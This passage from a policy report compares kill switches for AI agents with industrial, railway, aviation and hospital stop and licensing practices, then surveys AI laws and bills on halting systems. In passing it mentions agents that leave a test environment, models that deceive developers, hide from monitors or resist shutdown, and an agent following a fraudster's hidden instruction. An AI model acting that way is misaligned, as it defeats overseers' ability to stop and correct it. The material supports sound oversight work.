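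ISO 13850 also separates resetting from restarting. Someone must reset the emergency stop where it was triggered, and the reset permits a restart but doesn't start the machine. Similarly, restoring an agent's credentials shouldn't also release the payments that were waiting when it stopped; somebody should review them first.

The comparison is weaker after a stop, because a person can see that a robot arm has stopped moving but can't see an agent's leftover work.

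### The escalator, the plant and the railway

Perez uses escalators, chemical plants and railways to show how stopping becomes harder as systems become more dangerous and more connected. An escalator is the simplest case because anyone can see the danger and press the button, and stopping is usually safe. Yet in February 2026, riders walked past a man trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a Boston-area station for more than 20 minutes before an employee stopped it. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents aren't enough to prove that the campaign worked, but it cost little compared with rebuilding an escalator.

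Professionals also fail to use stops. When an airliner's approach to the runway is unstable, the pilots are supposed to abandon the landing and go around. Perez cites a study that found they do so only about 3% of the time. A written rule that staff must stop an agent that behaves suspiciously may have as little effect, unless software blocks its payments or staff regularly practice the decision.

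Suddenly stopping a chemical plant may release heat, pressure or toxic material, so trained operators follow a written shutdown sequence, and automatic systems close valves when a measurement crosses a limit. Neither is reliable if people misread the signals. In 2014, staff at a DuPont plant in Texas attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar water problem. The cause was a toxic chemical, which escaped and killed four workers.

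Under California's refinery rules, any employee who notices a danger may recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge may order one. A company could similarly let any accounts payable clerk hold a payment, while a trained manager decides whether to shut down the agent.

Attackers can also target the shutdown system itself. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware built to reprogram the plant's emergency shutdown controllers. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. A company's kill switch needs protection too, because an attacker who can alter it may be able to keep an agent running or stop every agent at once.

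On a railway, stopping one train affects the others on the line. On modern British trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who decides whether to continue to the next platform. In 2013, passengers pulled the alarm when smoke filled a London Underground carriage, but they saw no response, and about 13 of them climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody told the passengers that it had. A clerk who reports a suspicious payment should likewise get an immediate answer, or they may try something less safe, such as changing the supplier's record by hand.

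Stopping a system can also remove what keeps it safe. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic with too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on its air brakes. A locomotive caught fire that night, and firefighters shut off its engine, as railway instructions directed. With no engine running, the air brakes slowly lost pressure. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

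An accounts-payable agent could have a similar role. Suppose it holds suspicious payments and renews each hold every hour. If an operator kills the agent, the holds expire and the payments go out. Before building a kill switch, a company should therefore list what each agent prevents as well as what it does.

On a railway, a controller can coordinate a stop. Perez argues that nobody has that role with AI agents, because the developer, the company using the agent and the infrastructure provider can each stop only part of the system.

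### Pilot ratings

In the United States, a pilot needs a type rating to command a jet or a large airplane. The rating covers one type of aircraft, so a captain can't command a different type without another rating. To earn it, the pilot trains on the type and passes a practical test that includes emergencies, such as an engine failure. Much of this can take place in a simulator, because waiting for real emergencies would be slow and dangerous. A company can similarly test an agent on rare events by sending forged invoices and failed payments through a copy of its systems.

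To carry passengers, a pilot with a type rating must also have made three takeoffs and three landings in that type within the past 90 days, and captains of jets need regular proficiency checks. These rules exist partly because people lose skills they don't use. A language model with fixed weights doesn't get worse at matching invoices when it goes unused, so time matters less than changes to the model, its tools or the work. A 90-day license is still useful as a backstop for changes that nobody noticed.

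The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can order a pilot to take a new test, and can suspend or revoke the pilot's certificate. A pilot who appeals can usually keep flying until the appeal is decided, unless the FAA issues an emergency order, which takes effect immediately. For agents, companies need only orders that take effect immediately, because an agent has no livelihood to protect during a review.

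The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of treating a changed system as the old one. Pilots with a type rating for earlier 737s could fly it after a short computer-based course. The course didn't explain a new automated system that could push the nose down, and that system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep the required training short, because airlines didn't want to pay for simulator sessions. AI vendors have a similar reason to call a new model a minor update, so the company using the agent should decide for itself whether the old license still applies.

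According to Perez, the FAA grounded the MAX within days of the second crash, before the cause was known, but let planes already in the air land. Its return required new software, new training and recertification, with no date set in advance. A suspended agent should also have to meet a condition before it returns, such as a fix that passes the tests. Aviation can wait because aircraft designs change slowly. The MAX stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months, and in that time a company might replace its agent's model several times.

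### Clinical privileges

Hospitals come closer to task-class licensing than airlines do. A medical license allows a doctor to practice medicine, but each hospital decides which procedures the doctor may perform there. A surgeon might have privileges to remove gallbladders but not to operate on the pancreas. Hospitals often grant privileges for a specialty's routine procedures as one group and require separate evidence for more difficult ones. A company can group an agent's task classes in the same way.

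The evidence usually includes training records, references and a log of past cases. An experienced colleague may observe a surgeon's first cases with a new privilege. The hospital then monitors results such as complications, and the surgeon has to reapply every few years. Hospitals have the same difficulty with rare tasks as companies do with changes of bank details. Even after a surgeon performs an operation ten times without a complication, the true complication rate could be as high as 26%.

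Hospitals can partly fill that gap with what they know about the surgeon's training, since someone who performs one difficult operation well can probably perform a similar one. That inference is less safe for language models, whose abilities are more uneven. An agent that handles complicated contracts well may still miss two swapped digits in an account number.

Medical procedures also have established names, and surgeons broadly agree on what each involves. Business tasks are less clearly defined. If a supplier's email contains an invoice, a refund request and a new address, it isn't obvious whether the agent handling it is matching an invoice or changing a supplier record. A surgeon who finds something unexpected during an operation can recognize the limits of the privilege and call a colleague. An agent may not notice that it has moved into another task class, so the limits have to be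 enforced in the payment system and the supplier file.

When delay could endanger a patient, an American hospital can suspend a doctor's privileges immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. It must report most suspensions longer than 30 days to a national data bank, which other hospitals check before granting privileges. Companies have no equivalent data bank for agents, so if one company suspends an agent for paying forged invoices, another may license the same product the next day.

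Surgeons and pilots can lose their income and reputation along with their authority, so they have a personal reason to be careful and to ask for help. An agent has no comparable stake, and telling it that its license is at risk is only another instruction. The company can give others a stake instead, for example by making the vendor pay for certain errors or by judging the head of accounts payable on losses as well as savings.

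When a hospital suspends one surgeon, the others can usually keep operating because they don't all share the same fault. Copies of an AI agent often do, so if one copy accepts a forged invoice, the company should suspend that task class for every copy with the same model, prompt and tools. It also needs enough trained staff to do the work during the suspension.

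## What laws and standards require

Trading firms and machine builders must follow detailed rules on stopping, but laws written for AI contain much less on the subject. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from governments, standards bodies and companies and found a binding stop requirement in only seven. An instrument counted if it let a public authority order a halt, required a company to carry one out, or required a developer to build in the means of stopping.

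| Instrument | What has to stop | Who stops it | On whose decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A high-risk system | The person overseeing it, or the company using it | Their own |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | An automated information service | Whoever receives the request | The head of any central government agency |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI | A breach of safety duties, which may mean no longer providing the system | The operator | The science minister, after an investigation |
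| Vietnam, Law on AI | A system involved in a serious incident | Its developer or provider | Their own, or a state agency's |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Illegal content, or the whole service | The provider | Its own, or a regulator's |
| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | A service with a major security threat | The provider | Its own, or a regulator's |
| California, AI Transparency Act | A licensee's use of a system that can no longer label its output | The provider and the licensee | Set by the statute; public lawyers can sue |

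The survey slightly understates how often the law requires a stop, because 13 of its 40 instruments are American state laws on companion chatbots. Those laws mostly concern users in distress, and none of them requires a stop. Seven of the other 27 instruments do, but only the EU act, Korea's informatization act and Vietnam's law provide for stopping a system while it runs. The other four provide for withdrawing a service or someone's right to use it.

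None of the seven instruments fully covers coordination, evidence and restart. Suppose the accounts-payable agent's model runs at one company, its program at a second and its payments at a bank. No instrument requires the three to stop together or agree on an order of steps. The EU act comes closest with a chain of notices, but it only determines who notifies whom. China's 2026 measures require a provider that stops a service over a security threat to keep the relevant records. No instrument specifies who may restart the agent or what evidence they need to do so.

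### The EU's stop button

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act is the best-known stop requirement for AI. A high-risk system must allow the person overseeing it to intervene, or to "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must then halt in a safe state. The provider, usually the company that developed the system or sells it under its own name, must make this possible.

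This article's requirement for a stop button covers only high-risk AI systems, and it doesn't apply yet. High-risk systems include those used for purposes such as hiring, education and assessing a person's credit, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. An agent that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but one that pays invoices normally wouldn't. The EU postponed the high-risk duties through an amending law that took effect in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

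Even then, the act will not define a safe state. An agent stopped partway through a batch may be idle but have left the company's accounts in disorder. Before selling a system, the provider must document the oversight measures the system needs and explain them in the instructions for use. But the act doesn't require anyone to confirm after a stop that the system is no longer running, which is the main thing a stop drill measures.

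No public authority can operate the kill switch either. Authorities can have a dangerous system taken off the market, and the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Such an order could indirectly stop an invoice agent by removing the model it runs on. A provider that refuses to comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

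### Korea's emergency shutdown

Article 60 of South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central administrative agency ask a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to.

Under this article, the science minister can recommend, but not require, that companies build an emergency shutdown. A company could therefore receive a binding request to use a switch it never had to build. Perez also doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because so many agencies share it and none has an organization dedicated to it. Korea's newer AI act, in force since January 2026, adds funding for research on how to implement the shutdown.

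Article 60 also requires a threat to someone's life or body, so Korean officials couldn't use it against an agent that sends a company's money to a fraudster.

Vietnam's law applies in more situations and divides responsibilities more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, and a state agency can also require a suspension. Perez considers this the most complete assignment of responsibility for stopping a system in any national law surveyed. However, the law doesn't specify how several companies should stop one agent together.

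### Voluntary standards and guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Its item MANAGE 2.4 calls for mechanisms to override, disengage or deactivate an AI system whose behavior is inconsistent with its intended use. They should be "in place and applied", with people assigned to them. An auditor could reasonably ask a company to demonstrate these mechanisms, but NIST leaves the method and speed to the company. A customer can make the item binding by writing it into a contract.

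Guidance on agents addresses daily operations more directly. Britain and Singapore had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, according to Perez, so companies there rely on it more. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued advice in August 2026 that covers emergency controls and limiting access to what the task requires. Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI asks organizations to limit an agent's autonomy and tool access before deployment, and to define when a person must give approval.

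Guidance like this is easier to revise than a statute and can go into more detail. But a company can adopt the simple parts, such as naming a responsible manager, and leave out the technical limits on what an agent can do in the payment system.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have also published voluntary frameworks for their own models. Perez finds that these frameworks cover delaying a model's development or release, but not stopping a model that is already running. Microsoft's older standard for its own products goes further by requiring developers to describe how to roll a system back and how long a rollback takes to reach every endpoint.

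### American law and the bills in Congress

The United States has no federal law on stopping a running AI system. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, including a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York, but only 24 hours in either state if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. Neither law gives anyone the authority to stop the model. The accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary and mostly concerns internal and external audits, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

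In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut down a model, its training and every derivative under their control. The governor vetoed the bill.

The most detailed proposal now is the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on July 23. It covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, at market prices. A company is covered if it sells access to such a system and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would have to be able to:

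- stop the model from producing output;
- cut off its users;
- suspend a particular account, user or "use pattern";
- shut the system down.

The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include interference with a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitor, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would check this by audit or inspection.

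The bill requires stronger evidence than any law in force, but it doesn't require a company to demonstrate its switch before an emergency, and the department's published shutdown standards would be voluntary. An untested switch could fail the first time a company needed it. A yearly drill would be an obvious addition, since EU trading firms already test their controls every year.

The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach, which prompted much of the interest in the bill, began in such a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. It's unclear whether the department could have intervened. The bill defines red-teaming as work in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but it has no such definition for "other structured testing".

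The Stop Rogue AI Act is aimed at organizations where agents run. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), it would direct NIST to write standards for finding every agent on an organization's systems, verifying who built and operates it, monitoring it, and revoking its access at any time. Federal agencies and contractors would have to apply these safeguards when buying and deploying agents, while other companies could treat the standards as guidance. Of the three bills, it would do the most to address incomplete lists of running agents, which hampered OpenAI's shutdown in July.

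Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States, and the developer would decide whether to use it. On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A single objection blocks such a request, so the outcome is little evidence of how the whole Senate would vote.

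None of the three had become law by early December 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wanted it passed before this Congress ended. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in several AI measures, including mandatory kill switches, but the firm expects divided government to make the measures' scope and timing uncertain.

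### What a company that uses agents has to do

Most of these duties fall on developers. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would not cover a company that runs an accounts-payable agent for its own use, because the company doesn't sell access to the model. But the company could still lose the model at short notice if the department acted against the developer.

Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act will require a company that uses a high-risk system to suspend use if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used according to the instructions. The company must then inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It has to make this judgment itself, often without being able to inspect the model. If it suspends its applicant-screening agent, other customers can keep using the same product.

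A company can take on a provider's duties without intending to if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. For example, a company that buys a general office agent and uses it to rank job applicants may have to supply the stop button, even though another company runs the model. The original provider must cooperate and give reasonable technical access, but the act is mainly concerned with help in proving compliance, not help during a stop. The buyer should therefore put the stop in systems it controls, such as its applicant database and outgoing email.

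In Korea, an emergency shutdown request can go to a user as well as a developer. A company there should at least know who would receive the request and whether that person could stop the agent.

### Whether any law requires task classes

Perez's descriptions of the seven binding instruments include no requirement that a company authorize its agents one task class at a time. The survey covered duties to stop, not rules on granting authority, so such a requirement could still exist elsewhere in the forty instruments.

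The EU AI Act regulates by use. The same model can be free of high-risk duties when it matches invoices but subject to them when it ranks job applicants. The act's categories depend on the danger to health, safety and people's rights, while a task class also depends on what the company could lose and whether it could reverse the action. Changing a supplier's bank details, for example, doesn't seem to fit any high-risk category. The act also imposes duties before a system is sold, whereas a task-class license depends on an agent's record at work.

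The "use pattern" in the AI Kill Switch Act resembles a task class applied to shutdowns. In principle, a developer could suspend agents that run code unattended and leave ordinary conversation available. But the bill doesn't define "use pattern", and a developer sees only the requests that reach its model, so it may not be able to tell whether an agent is drafting a payment or releasing one.

The closest equivalents to a task-class license are in voluntary guidance, in the six cybersecurity agencies' advice on graduated autonomy and Britain's advice on task-limited access. The Stop Rogue AI Act would add standards for detecting agents that act outside their approved limits, which presupposes that someone has written those limits down. For now, companies license their agents by task class to protect themselves or because a customer, insurer or auditor asks them to.

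### Whether governments should require a switch

Supporters of a mandate argue that people outside a company can't rely on a kill switch that the company is free to leave out. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu points out that no law guarantees developers can shut down their most powerful models when something goes wrong. Another argues that developers who can stop their agents will win customers from those who can't. If so, that weakens the case for a law, because developers would build the switch anyway. The better argument is that most of the harm from a runaway agent may fall on people who never chose the product, as it did on Hugging Face.

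Timing is another reason. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) argue in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that governments must build the capacity to halt AI before they need it. They address stopping dangerous AI development worldwide, a far larger task than stopping a finance department's agent, but the same reasoning applies because nobody can add a fence to a payment system during an incident.

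A government-ordered shutdown would also disrupt companies that did nothing wrong. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises this business continuity concern. If many companies pay suppliers through agents on one model, a shutdown order could leave each of them with a half-finished batch of payments.

The bill's supporters can reply that it includes milder measures. When writing the rules, the department would have to consider slowing a model, disabling one capability, or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. It would also have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. Requiring the ability to suspend selected users could even reduce outages. In June, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from everyone because it couldn't identify the users covered by the government's directive. But a company's supplier payments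 are rarely critical infrastructure, and users would learn of an order only after the department issued it, so companies would still need a tested substitute or staff who can do the work.

An administration could use a shutdown order to punish a developer it disliked. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* emphasizes that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. The usual answer is that the government wouldn't operate the switch itself. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out the order, and the department would get no direct access to its servers. The order would also have to be proportionate, and the department would have to report it to Congress.

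These safeguards are weaker than they look. A developer could ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force while it decided. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. Defying the order for those five days could bring penalties of up to $100 million. The developer could also go to a federal appeals court, but the order would have no expiry date. The trigger is also broad, because "loss of control", read literally, includes a model pursuing any goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. That could describe an invoice agent that follows a fraudster's hidden instruction.

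Perez would keep an emergency power but require each order to state its reasons, expire after a short period unless renewed, and set the conditions for resuming. Affected parties would get a prompt review. These changes would weaken the objection considerably and would barely hinder the government in a real emergency, when it could easily show that the danger continued.

Kennedy's bill avoids the problem by leaving the decision with the developer. Paul objected that an open-ended mandate could still reach search engines and medical software. The thresholds in the House bill largely address this objection, although a hospital's software might depend on a covered model. But if the decision is left to developers, they can have the required switch and still not use it, and unused stops were common in the incident records.

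A developer can stop a model on its own servers, but not a copy that someone else has downloaded. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) adds that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single machine to turn off. The AI Kill Switch Act applies to companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar, so it may not cover a developer that only publishes its model for download. An order could also push users from a hosted model to a downloaded one that the government can't reach.

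This limits what a mandate can achieve, but many business agents depend on hosted models, and the switch would work for those. To reach the other copies, governments would need some control over the hardware. One proposal is to build chips that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renews their authorization, much as an agent's access ends when its token expires. Barnett and colleagues rate such hardware controls as low in technological readiness, meaning that they lack even working prototypes. They also concede that such measures would greatly expand government authority over AI. Who renews the authorization would then matter even more than who can order a shutdown, because a regulator could stop every chip by withholding renewal.
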